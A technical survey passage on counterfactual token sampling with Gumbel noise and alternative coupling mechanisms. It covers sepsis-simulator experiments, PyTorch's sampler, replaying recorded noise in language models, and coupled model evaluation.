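The Gumbel-max trick gives the probability of winning that contest as a softmax, which equals one over the sum in the formula. Dividing by $p_i$ conditions on $i$ having been observed.

Suppose C is observed. A was 7 times as likely as C before the change and is 3 times as likely after it, so it contributes the larger ratio, 7, to the sum. B went from twice as likely as C to 6 times as likely, so it contributes 6. C contributes 1. The sum is 14, so the outcome stays C with probability $(1/14)/0.1 = 0.714$.

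Whether C switches to B depends on how far C's noise exceeds B's. For C to have been observed, its noise had to exceed B's by at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. For C to win again, its noise has to exceed B's by at least $\log 6$, or 1.79. The lead was 2.49 in the noise inferred earlier for an observed C, so C stayed. With a lead between 0.69 and 1.79, C would have switched to B.

The counterfactual probabilities all follow from the closed form, the switches that stability rules out, and the changed model's overall probabilities. The entries are rounded.

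| Observed token | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B | Counterfactual C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.429 | 0.531 | 0.041 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.286 | 0.714 |

C's probability is 0.1 both before and after the change, but some draws that gave C now give B, and equally many that gave A now give C. Over all draws, the token stays the same 57% of the time, compared with 34% if the changed model used fresh noise. No coupling could keep the token the same more than 60% of the time, which is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of each token's two probabilities.

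The shortfall comes entirely from C. An outcome can stay in at most $\min(p_i, q_i)$ of all draws, and Moulton and Jiang (2018), in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions*, prove that at least two outcomes always reach this limit, the ones with the largest and smallest ratios (here B and A). They proved the same formula using exponential waiting times before anyone applied it to Gumbel-max causal models. They were designing a way to find similar documents by giving them matching codes. The formula also appears in *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025), which uses the coupling to speed up image generation.

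### Simulated sepsis patients

Oberst and Sontag tested their procedure on a simple simulator of sepsis treatment. Each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

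The researchers deliberately set up a bad policy that would look good. The simulated doctors followed a near-optimal policy computed with full knowledge of the simulator, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. From 1,000 of the doctors' trajectories, each at most 20 steps long, the researchers estimated an MDP that left out glucose and diabetes, then computed the best policy for that incomplete model. To measure how much the results varied, they repeated the process 100 times with new patients, and did the same with nothing hidden. The table gives mean rewards, with brackets showing the range that covers 95% of the runs.

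| Quantity | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under the doctors' policy | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on the training patients | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on other patients | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| Learned policy, simulation from the estimated MDP | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
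| Learned policy, true reward | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

The learned policy did far better than the doctors' policy in the estimated MDP but far worse in the simulator. Hiding glucose and diabetes cannot fully explain this gap, since the policy also did badly when the model included them. The full model has 1,440 states instead of 144, and 1,000 patients may be too few to estimate it.

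Counterfactual replay was just as optimistic on average, because it used the same faulty transition probabilities, but it was useful for finding the fault. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual trajectories for each of the 1,000 patients in one run and took the most common outcome. They then sorted the patients into nine groups by what had happened (death, discharge or neither) and what would have happened under the learned policy. About 10% had died but would supposedly have lived, and Oberst and Sontag flagged these patients' records for review.

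The error was visible in one such patient's record. In all five replays, the learned policy stopped treatment and the patient soon went home. The actual record included the glucose readings missing from the model, and they were dangerously low at several of the moments when the policy would have stopped treatment. Because glucose problems were rare in the training data, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so the estimated MDP gave this patient a high chance of discharge.

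The experiment demonstrates the procedure on a problem built to contain this kind of error. It doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer would find this way compared with reading records at random. Oberst and Sontag also leave to later work the question of how much the trajectories depend on the choice of Gumbel noise. In *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (2019), Oberst later applied the procedure to real patient data to examine a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

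Ji and colleagues, including Oberst and Sontag, later examined the same policy without inferring any noise. They preferred ordinary simulations from the estimated model, partly because these require fewer causal assumptions, and compared them with the medical records of intensive-care patients. One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in that state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressors, while the learned policy's action was 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose. Doctors had chosen the policy's action in only six of the 632 instances of that state in the training data. In most of the simulations the patient left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which the clinicians considered implausible. Ordinary simulation was thus enough to find serious faults in a published policy, so the reason to infer noise is to get an answer about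 the particular patient.

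## The dispute over whether Gumbel noise is the right choice (2021 to 2026)

In the three-token example, counterfactual stability determines what happens to an observed A or B, but not to an observed C. Let $x$ be the share of all draws that give C under both models. The two models' token probabilities and $x$ then determine the rest of the joint distribution.

| | Changed model gives A | Changed model gives B | Changed model gives C |
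|---|---|---|---|
| Original model gave A | 0.3 | 0.3 + x | 0.1 − x |
| Original model gave B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Original model gave C | 0 | 0.1 − x | x |

Any $x$ from 0 to 0.1 gives a stable coupling, in which the token stays the same in 50% to 60% of draws. With Gumbel noise, $x = 1/14$ and the token stays the same in 57.1% of draws. Stability provides no reason to prefer this to the 60% at the top of the range.

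### Couplings that keep more outcomes

A coupling is called maximal if it keeps the outcome the same as often as the two distributions allow. Lorberbom and colleagues show that Gumbel-max is generally not maximal, though it never falls short by more than a factor of two.

They also prove that with three options no mechanism can be maximal for every pair of distributions. For example, suppose three models give A, B and C the probabilities (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Any two of them have one token in common, and a maximal coupling makes them produce it on the same draws. So the first two models must produce A on the same half of the draws. On the other half, the first produces B and the second produces C. The third model would then have to produce both B and C on those draws, which is impossible, because it must match the first model whenever that produces B and the second whenever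 that produces C.

Unlike a coupling built for one known pair of models, a mechanism has to turn noise into tokens for the original model without knowing what the changed model will be.

### Learning a mechanism that reduces variance

Lorberbom and colleagues propose choosing the mechanism by a measurable criterion, such as the variance of an estimated effect. Suppose the tokens A, B and C carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the change to the model raises the average reward from 1.4 to 1.8. The average difference between paired draws is 0.4 under every coupling, but its variance is 0.80 with independent noise, 0.35 with Gumbel noise and 0.24 with inverse-transform sampling in the order A, B, C. With a lower variance, a researcher needs fewer samples to estimate the effect.

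Their main construction first draws a hidden cluster independently of the model's probabilities, then applies Gumbel-max to that cluster's token probabilities. A neural network sets the token probabilities for each cluster, and their average across clusters must equal the model's probabilities. With a single cluster, this is ordinary Gumbel-max.

Ten equally likely clusters can close the gap in the three-token example. One cluster always produces C under both models. In the other nine, the original model gives A and B probabilities of 7/9 and 2/9, and the changed model gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging over the clusters gives each model's token probabilities from the example, and the token now stays the same in 60% of draws.

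Lorberbom and colleagues train the network to reduce the chosen loss, using a smooth approximation in place of picking the largest score. To infer the noise behind an observed outcome, they sample a cluster conditional on that outcome, then apply the usual top-down method within the cluster.

The table shows the variances measured on artificial problems. "Random" means two unrelated random distributions. "Mirrored" means the second distribution is the first in reverse order. In the last two columns, one distribution rises steadily along the list of outcomes and the other falls.

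| Mechanism | Linear reward, random | Linear reward, mirrored | Random increasing reward | Irregular reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 16.51 | 21.34 | 2.73 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-max | 14.02 | 18.84 | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Inverse-transform sampling | 8.14 | 12.59 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Learned clusters | 8.76 | 13.47 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Best possible coupling | 8.14 | 12.59 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The learned mechanism beats Gumbel-max in every column. Inverse-transform sampling is optimal when the reward rises along the list of outcomes, and worse than independent noise when it doesn't. However, the rewards in the last column were known during training, so sorting the outcomes by reward before applying inverse-transform sampling would have reached the optimum there too, without any learning.

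Lorberbom and colleagues also trained mechanisms to keep outcomes the same. When the training pairs were all close to one pair of distributions, the learned mechanisms kept outcomes the same nearly as often as possible. As the pairs became more varied, this rate fell to about that of Gumbel-max. On the sepsis simulator, they assigned random rewards to the states and examined single time steps in which the doctors' action and the learned policy's action could lead to different next states. The learned mechanisms gave a lower variance than Gumbel-max and inverse-transform sampling, including for pairs of distributions that differed slightly from those in training.

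Low variance is a good reason to choose a mechanism for estimating an average, because the coupling is then only a computational device. It is a weaker reason when the question is how one patient would have fared or how one sentence would have read. Two researchers with different reward functions would train different mechanisms and get different counterfactuals from the same models. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a mechanism this way may look unprincipled, since no experiment can confirm or reject the choice. They reply that a user who values a principle such as stability can build it into the loss.

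### Outcomes with a natural order

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, object that stability can allow the kind of counterfactual it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best, with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) without treatment and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) with it. Doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Yet if an untreated patient's outcome was "better", stability allows the counterfactual outcome "bad" with treatment, because the probability of "bad" stays the same while that of "better" falls by a third.

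With Gumbel noise, the patient stays at "better" with probability 0.667, moves up to "best" with probability 0.273 and drops to "bad" with probability 0.061. Inverse-transform sampling in the order bad, better, best never gives "bad" here, because the patient's random number lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and under treatment that range covers only "better" and "best". The dependence on order that Oberst and Sontag objected to is an advantage when the outcomes have a natural order.

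Sinnott and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the mechanism. They use Gumbel noise for categories without an order, such as types of loan, and a single shared noise value for ordered ones, such as levels of credit risk. To measure the effect of a wrong choice, they built artificial causal models with known counterfactuals. Using the Gumbel mechanism on ordered outcomes roughly tripled the error in the counterfactuals, although the model fitted the observed data about equally well. More training data improved the fit but didn't remove the error. Imposing a false order on unordered categories, by contrast, worsened the fit.

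This suggests using Gumbel noise for most tokens, which have no natural order. Digits are an exception because they are ordered. If a model rates essays from 1 to 5 and an edit to the model raises its ratings overall, Gumbel noise can still lower a particular essay's rating, just as it sometimes moved the patient from "better" to "bad".

### Bounds over all admissible mechanisms

Haugh and Singal compute the range of answers across all admissible mechanisms instead of choosing one. In their main example, a legal case, an insurer wrongly refused for some time to pay for a woman's breast cancer scans, and she later died of the disease. The court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid.

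The true stage of the cancer is hidden, so the method first samples 100 possible histories of the disease that fit her records. An optimiser then finds the highest and lowest probability of survival by varying the unknown joint probabilities of what would happen to the same patient in different circumstances, for instance with the cancer detected and with it missed. These joint probabilities must agree with the known probabilities for each circumstance taken separately. The same unknowns appear at each six-month step and are multiplied together, which makes this a polynomial optimisation problem. A naive formulation has more than $10^{41}$ variables, but ruling out impossible transitions leaves 16,124. A five-year history took about two hours to solve.

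In one version of the case, the woman died undiagnosed. Whatever the mechanism, the probability that she would have survived with regular scans was at least 0.85. The upper and lower bounds on this probability were about 10 percentage points apart, about 5 with stability imposed, and at most about 1 under the assumption that a better intervention never leads to a worse outcome.

In another version, doctors found the cancer one period before her death and treated it. Death under treatment had a probability of only about 0.01 per period, so her death suggests an aggressive cancer. The lower bound on survival was close to 0, and the bounds were wide unless Haugh and Singal added one of the two assumptions.

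Oberst and Sontag had left open whether Gumbel-max is the only mechanism that is stable for every possible distribution. Haugh and Singal conclude that it is not unique, because the two bounds under stability would coincide if it were, and they differ by 5 points. However, their model contains only a finite list of distributions, and a mechanism that is stable on that list might not extend to one that is stable for every possible distribution.

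Lally and colleagues compute such bounds for Markov decision processes without an optimiser. They treat each noise value as a lookup table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action, so a causal model is a probability distribution over these tables. With three tokens and two models there are nine lookup tables, one for each cell of the table at the start of this section. The number of lookup tables grows exponentially for larger problems, but the bounds on a counterfactual step depend only on two next-state distributions, one for the observed state and action and one for the counterfactual state and action. This makes it possible to write the bounds as formulas.

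The 2026 paper also accounts for uncertainty in the transition probabilities, which researchers usually estimate from limited data. It replaces each probability with an interval and gives bounds that hold for every value in the intervals and every admissible mechanism. The method then searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good outcome in all these cases. For example, a different drug dose might appear to save a patient under the best estimates but not under other probabilities that also fit the data. The paper also derives bounds that assume Gumbel noise and account only for the statistical uncertainty.

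Without further assumptions, such bounds often run from 0 to 1, which makes them useless. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and a second condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual, and outcomes that could have occurred but didn't cannot become more likely. In the three-token example, monotonicity caps the probability that an observed C switches to B at 0.6, which is B's probability under the changed model. Stability rules out a switch to A, so the probability that C stays is at least 0.4. Under the Gumbel-max model, it is 0.714.

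A language model's probabilities are known exactly, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the mechanism, but the bounds still widen quickly over a string. If ten steps in a row have the same probabilities as this one, whatever the earlier tokens were, the probability that all ten tokens stay the same can be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%, and Gumbel noise gives 3.5%.

### The argument from Thurstone and Yellott

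Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other stable mechanisms may exist, but defend Gumbel noise with an argument from choice theory. Suppose a choice among more than two options comes from adding independent, identically distributed noise to each option's logit and taking the largest sum, as in Thurstone's model. If the resulting probabilities are softmax probabilities, the noise must be Gumbel. This follows from a theorem Yellott proved in 1977.

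The theorem requires the probabilities to match for more than one set of logits. For example, if three tokens have equal logits, any continuous noise distribution gives each of them a probability of one third. Yellott's version specifies the choice probabilities for every subset of the options. Language models come close to choosing from subsets in practice, because many samplers discard all but the $k$ most likely tokens before drawing. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this truncation as part of the model, which assigns the discarded tokens a very low logit.

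With only two options, other noise distributions also work, but they all give the same counterfactuals because the difference between the two noise values must still be logistic.

Yellott also showed that a weaker requirement than Luce's Choice Axiom is enough to identify the Gumbel distribution within Thurstone's model. Someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should presumably be as likely to take coffee from a tray with ten identical cups of each drink as from a tray with one of each. Among Thurstone's models, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies.

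The argument therefore depends on the premise that each token has its own noise value, which is added to its logit and doesn't change when the logits do. This premise is so strong that independence isn't even needed. Token $k$ wins when

$$G_j - G_k < \ell_k - \ell_j \quad \text{for every other token } j.$$

As a function of the logits, the probability of this event is the joint distribution function of the noise differences. Requiring softmax probabilities for every set of logits fixes the distribution of those differences. The differences alone determine which token is selected, so the requirement also fixes all the counterfactuals. This argument does not apply to inverse-transform sampling or the learned clusters, because neither adds a fixed noise value to each logit.

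Ravfogel and colleagues call their use of Thurstone's model "an appeal to precedent" and point to its long use in research on decision-making. They also cite its simplicity and stability. But the precedent comes from studies of people, where Thurstone's noise represented an unknown process in the observer. That precedent gives no direct reason to think that a language model's randomness belongs to separate tokens.

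Words with similar meanings show a drawback of the premise. Suppose a model wrote "big", and an edit then makes "big" almost impossible without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. With Gumbel noise, the replacement is distributed exactly like a fresh draw from the remaining tokens, because the fact that "big" won gives no information about how the others rank. The original choice of "big" therefore does not favor "large", though a reader might expect it to. The argument about noise differences shows that correlated noise cannot fix this while the model keeps its softmax probabilities. A mechanism with clusters could favor "large" by putting it in the same cluster as "big", but someone would have to decide which words belong together.

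### How real samplers draw tokens

Another reply is that no philosophical choice is needed, because the sampler is a program and anyone can read what it does. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, draws from a list of probabilities with `torch.multinomial`. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, the function draws a random number $E_i$ from the exponential distribution for each option $i$, divides the option's probability by it, and returns the option with the largest result.

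This is the Gumbel-max trick in another form. Taking logarithms doesn't change which result is largest, so

$$\arg\max_i \frac{p_i}{E_i} = \arg\max_i \left[\log p_i - \log E_i\right].$$

An exponential random number can be written as $E_i = -\log U_i$, with $U_i$ uniform between 0 and 1. The last term, $-\log E_i$, is then $-\log(-\log U_i)$, the formula for standard Gumbel noise.

The user who started the thread had in effect run a Gumbel counterfactual by accident. They reset the random generator to the same seed, passed in different probabilities and kept getting the same results, so they suspected the function was ignoring the probabilities. The reply explains that the results do depend on the probabilities, and that other seeds sometimes show a difference.

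PyTorch's developers adopted this method for speed. The code change *torch.multinomial : fast-path for replacement=False* introduced it for draws without replacement, where an option can come up only once. In a benchmark with 500,000 options on an ordinary processor, it cut the time from 3.8 seconds to 0.07. A later change, *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial*, extended it to all single draws on ordinary processors and Apple's graphics chips, and noted that the code for Nvidia's chips already worked this way. Generating a token takes a single draw, so it uses this method. Some projects write their own code for the same steps, such as *moshi/utils/sampling.py* in the speech model Moshi.

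So when PyTorch draws a token from the full vocabulary, the Gumbel model describes what the program does, and reusing the same random numbers produces a Gumbel counterfactual. Real code can depart slightly from this model. Another forum thread, *Bug in torch.multinomial*, reports that one version of the function gave modestly wrong output, apparently because of a fault in the exponential random number generator.

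A small change in the surrounding code can matter much more. If a program sorts the tokens by probability before it calls the function, each noise value belongs to a rank instead of a token. In the three-token example, the order is A, B, C at first and B, A, C after the probabilities change. If the original model produced B, the second-ranked token won. The probability of the second rank rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a larger factor than for the first or third, so the second-ranked token is certain to win again. That token is now A, so the observed B always turns into A, even though B's probability tripled and A's fell by more than half.

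The program still uses Gumbel noise and draws every token with the correct probability, but its counterfactuals violate stability. Reading the code therefore gives an answer, but that answer can depend on a sorting step that nobody chose with counterfactuals in mind. Other software may use inverse-transform sampling, which Beckers describes as standard. If a person wrote the text, there is no sampler to examine, and using Gumbel noise is purely an assumption.

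## Replaying recorded noise after changing the text or the model (2024 to 2025)

Someone who controls the sampler can make it use Gumbel noise and record that noise, then generate counterfactual strings without guessing how the original text was produced. Chatzi and colleagues released such a sampler in September 2024 and ran it on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They keep the model fixed and change an earlier word in a response to see how the rest would have read.

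### The causal graph and the stored random states

Their causal graph joins the network's equation and the sampler's equation into a chain with one link per token. The prompt and the noise values have no causes inside the graph and are independent of each other. Responses vary in length, but the graph has a fixed number of steps, so every step after the end token adds an empty token.

An intervention at step $i$ replaces the whole text up to that point with a modified text $\tilde{s}$. The rest follows one token at a time:

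$$s'_i = \tilde{s}, \qquad s'_t = s'_{t-1} \circ f_T\big(f_D(s'_{t-1}),\, U_t\big) \quad \text{for } t > i,$$

where $\circ$ appends a token to a text. The modified text may have more or fewer tokens than the text it replaces. The first regenerated token still receives $U_{i+1}$, the noise that produced the first token after the change in the original response, so the two continuations start out aligned.

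Tutorial slides from MPI-SWS, the research institute where the group works, show how a replay can change the last word of the response that calls blue the color of the sea. In the original response, "ocean", "sky", "sea" and other words share the probability, and the noise for "sea" is large enough to select it. If the text says "green" instead of "blue", "trees" gets most of the probability. The noise for "sea" is unchanged but no longer large enough to select it, so the replay produces "trees".

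Storing the noise for a 1,000-token response from Llama 3 would mean saving about 128 million values, one at each step for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The program of Chatzi and colleagues saves only the state of the random number generator at each step and recomputes the noise from it during the replay. In PyTorch, each state consists of 16 integers, so the whole response needs 16,000. The network has to run again for every new token, so a replay takes about as much computation as ordinary generation.

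### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 for a short fantasy story about a captain, with a happy or sad ending. The model wrote about Captain Lyra, who has spent years looking for the Golden Isle, which grants one wish to whoever finds it. When she lands there and touches a chest of gold, the isle fades away, and she realizes she has lost the love of her crew and family. The researchers then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again at the same temperature of 0.9.

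With fresh noise, the new story diverges from the original after a few words. In this version, Maeve is looking for a sea goddess who grants eternal youth, and she ends up with a small carved box. With the recorded noise, the second sentence matches the original word for word, and the stories diverge only when the captain sights the island. Maeve then wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, who walks out of the mist and kisses her, which replaces the original's sad ending with a happy one.

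If the name had stayed the same, the replay would have reproduced Lyra's story exactly, so the new name must have caused the difference. Chatzi and colleagues find this surprising, since the name seems irrelevant to the plot, and conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes.

But a small change in the probabilities can cause a large change in the text. Suppose the new name moves 1% of the probability from some tokens to others at each step. Then each token has at least a 1% chance of changing, and a story of 150 tokens has at least a 78% chance of changing somewhere. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text, and its probabilities may differ by far more than 1%.

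They tried three other edits to the same first sentence. In one, they renamed the ship, and the wording stayed the same until the chest appeared, when a rival captain turned up and defeated Lyra. In another, they deleted the word "trusty", and only the last few words changed, so that the captain is lost at sea instead of haunted by what might have been.

The third edit replaced "the endless sea" with "the endless blue". Almost immediately, "she had" became "she'd", but then the original wording returned for more than thirty words. This is probably because the edit replaced one token with one token. The noise is recorded by position, and at each position it tends to be large for the token that was originally chosen there. After a one-for-one swap, every later word can keep its position and the noise that favored it. If a replay inserts an extra token, each later word moves one position past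 the noise that favored it.

### How close the replays stay to the original

For a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues generated responses to 2,000 questions from LMSYS Chat 1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They replaced one random token in the first half of each response and, separately, one in the second half. Each replacement was another token to which the model assigned a high probability at that point. They then had the model regenerate everything after the new token, once with fresh noise and once with the recorded noise.

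They compared each new ending with the original by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, scaled for length. The endings generated with recorded noise were closer to the original on both models and across the temperatures they tried. Llama 3's endings were closer than Ministral's with either kind of noise.

They also repeated the test on Llama 3 with inverse-transform sampling, using a fixed vocabulary order and one recorded random number per step. The resulting endings were closer to the original than those with fresh noise, but not as close as those with recorded Gumbel noise.

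Inverse-transform sampling can lose the original token even when that token's probability hasn't changed. For example, ten tokens might each have probability 0.1 until a change in the text moves all of the first token's probability to the tenth. The segments of the second to ninth tokens then slide down the line by their full length, so a number that used to give the second token now gives the third. Only the numbers that gave the tenth token still give the same token, so the output stays the same in 10% of draws, which is no better than with fresh noise. With Gumbel noise it stays the same in 83% of draws, and no mechanism could do better than 90%. Language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, which makes such slides less damaging and may explain why inverse-transform sampling still beat fresh noise in the experiment.

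The comparison confirms that Gumbel noise preserves more of the original on real text, as expected from counterfactual stability. It can't show which mechanism is right, because staying closer to the original doesn't make a replay the correct counterfactual.

Samplers that discard unlikely tokens either keep the $k$ most likely ones (top-k sampling) or keep the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to more than $p$ (top-p sampling). In both cases, Chatzi and colleagues choose the token with the largest noisy score among those that remain. Replays were again closer to the original than fresh samples were, but they warn that the truncated sampler may violate counterfactual stability.

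For example, suppose the sampler keeps only the two most probable tokens, and the probabilities of A, B and C change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.24, 0.26). The original token was B. Its probability has risen and A's has fallen, so stability rules out a switch from B to A. But B is now in third place, so the sampler discards it and may well choose A. The violation disappears if one uses the probabilities after truncation, because B's then falls from 0.22 to zero.

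### Fictional people with a different sex or race

Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They asked Llama 3 and Ministral three times each for census data on 50 fictional people, at a temperature of 0.8. Llama 3 produced 127 people in total and Ministral produced 158, instead of the 150 requested. The researchers then removed people with no income, which left 114 from Llama 3. Every entry lists age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order.

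For each person, the researchers changed the sex and replayed the rest of the entry. This measures the total effect of sex on income, including any effect through occupation or marital status. To measure the direct effect, they left all other attributes before income unchanged and replayed only the income.

With Llama 3, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. This was true of both the direct and the total effect, but the total effect varied more from person to person. Chatzi and colleagues call the effects moderate. They were not apparent in the original lists, where the men and women had the same median income. Differences in age or in the earlier entries of a list, or chance in such a small sample, could have masked them.

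They changed race in the same way and scored education from 1 (high school) to 5 (a doctorate or a professional degree such as law or medicine). With Ministral, Native Americans and Native Hawaiians would have had more education if they had been any other race, while Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities. Llama 3 gave similar results.

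Resampling with fresh noise after changing the attribute would estimate the same average effects, given enough samples. Replay needs fewer samples and also produces a result for each fictional person. That result depends on the order in which the attributes appear. Race comes after sex, so a replay that changes a man to a woman can also change the person's race, and the total effect includes the consequences of that change. Education comes after income, so income can influence education but not the other way round. The results describe only how the model fills in this particular form, not how it describes men and women in general.

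### Comparing several models on the same noise

Shared noise can also help to compare models. When two models take the same test, their answers are partly random, and if they draw their tokens separately, the comparison includes the randomness of both. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same institute, uses the same noise for all the models at each step, so that much of the randomness cancels out.

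The argument rests on a standard formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two models on a question, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y).$$

With separate noise, the covariance is zero. Sharing the noise does not change the average difference, but a positive covariance reduces the variance of that difference, so an evaluator needs proportionally fewer samples.

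For questions with a one-token answer, the closed form for the Gumbel coupling shows that the covariance is never negative. Let $k$ be the correct token, with probability $p_k$ under one model and $q_k$ under the other. The probability that both models produce it is one over the sum of the larger ratios, $\max(p_i/p_k,\, q_i/q_k)$. For every wrong token, the larger ratio is at most the sum of the two, and the correct token contributes exactly 1. So

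$$P(\text{both correct}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{p_k} + \dfrac{1}{q_k} - 1} \;\geq\; p_k q_k,$$

and $p_k q_k$ is the probability with separate noise. The second inequality holds because $(1/p_k - 1)(1/q_k - 1)$ cannot be negative.

Shared noise reduces the number of questions an evaluator needs, with the largest reduction for similar models, because the effect depends on how likely each model is to give each wrong answer. Suppose the models are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 on every question. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is 0.45, and the evaluator needs 180 questions for the gap of 0.1 to be twice its standard error. If every wrong answer is more likely relative to the correct one under the weaker model than under the stronger model, shared noise reduces the variance to 0.09, and 36 questions are enough. If the two models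 never give the same wrong answer, the variance with shared noise is about 0.34, and the evaluator needs about 134 questions.

In experiments with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on several benchmarks. Sharing noise does not remove real differences between questions, so if one model is better at history and the other at algebra, the evaluator still needs enough questions of both kinds.

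On benchmarks, shared noise leads to the same conclusions as separate noise but needs fewer samples. However, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the two can produce different rankings when more than two models are ranked by their win rates in pairwise comparisons. In each comparison, a judge sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

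A small example reproduces the effect. Models X and Z are copies of each other and give a good answer half the time on every prompt. Model Y gives a good answer 90% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. Every answer is a single token, good or bad, and if two answers are equally good, neither model wins.

| Model | Good answers | Win rate with separate noise | Win rate with shared noise |
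|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Y | 45% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Z | 50% | 26.3% | 12.5% |

With separate noise, X and Z each beat the other a quarter of the time by luck alone. With shared noise they always tie, so both lose those wins and Y moves to the top.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that evaluations should control for the randomness of sampling, but in this example doing so ranks the model with the fewest good answers first. The problem is how the win rate treats ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, X and Z rank above Y with either kind of noise, because the difference between two models' win rates then depends only on how often each gives a good answer. This fix doesn't always work when answers can have more than two levels of quality.

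The researchers also had a strong language model judge responses to prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The win rates again differed between separate and shared noise, so the effect also occurs outside constructed examples.

Models compared this way need the same vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a token, so in practice they usually come from the same family. For long responses, they also need to produce similar text, because once two responses diverge, the same noise is applied to next-token distributions that have less in common.

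### Recycling noise across related prompts

People who ask a model the same question in different words often get quite different answers. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, try to make the answers more alike by using the same noise for all of them. The calculation is the same as in a replay that changes the prompt and keeps the noise, although nobody starts from an observed answer and asks what would have happened otherwise.

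Their simpler method draws one set of Gumbel values for each position in the response and reuses them for every prompt. It has the same weakness seen in the captain stories, because two good answers to the same question may share many words but rarely in the same positions.

The second method recycles the noise after each step instead of using the same noise values at every position. A sampled token tends to have a large noise value, so with the same noise it would be too likely to be sampled again, and the text would no longer follow the model's probabilities.

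Waiting times make the recycling rule easy to derive. If token $i$ has noise $G_i$ and probability $p_i$, then $e^{-G_i}$ is a random wait with an average of 1, and the token uses it up at the rate $p_i$. The first token to use up its wait wins, at time $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the winning score. By then a losing token has used up $p_i e^{-M}$ of its wait. Since waits of this kind have no memory, what remains is distributed like a completely new wait. Turning it back into noise gives

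$$G_i' = -\log\left(e^{-G_i} - p_i e^{-M}\right).$$

The winner has no wait left, so it gets a new noise value. De Mijolla and colleagues write the rule equivalently in terms of the Gumbel distribution function. They prove that each token still has exactly the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it, so a reader who sees only one response could not tell it from an ordinary sample.

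In the three-token example, the noise values are −0.40 for A, 1.30 for B and 0.50 for C, and B wins. Recycling raises A's noise to 0.62 and C's to 0.75, and draws a new value for B. A's noise needs the larger correction because A's loss is stronger evidence of low noise than C's. Recycling would hardly change the noise of a losing token with a probability of one in ten thousand.

Most tokens in a large vocabulary are that unlikely at any given step, so they keep nearly the same noise from one step to the next. A token with unusually large noise keeps its advantage until the model uses it. When a token wins, its new noise value comes from a list drawn in advance for that token, so the second value for "sea" is the same whether "sea" first appears as the tenth token of a response or the fortieth.

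De Mijolla and colleagues tested both methods on 300 questions from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots. GPT-4o mini rephrased each question, and four models answered both versions at temperature 1, in at most 50 tokens. A separate model scored how similar in meaning the two answers were, out of 100.

| Model | Separate noise | Same noise at each position | Recycled noise | Recycled noise and combined rewordings |
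|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Mistral | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
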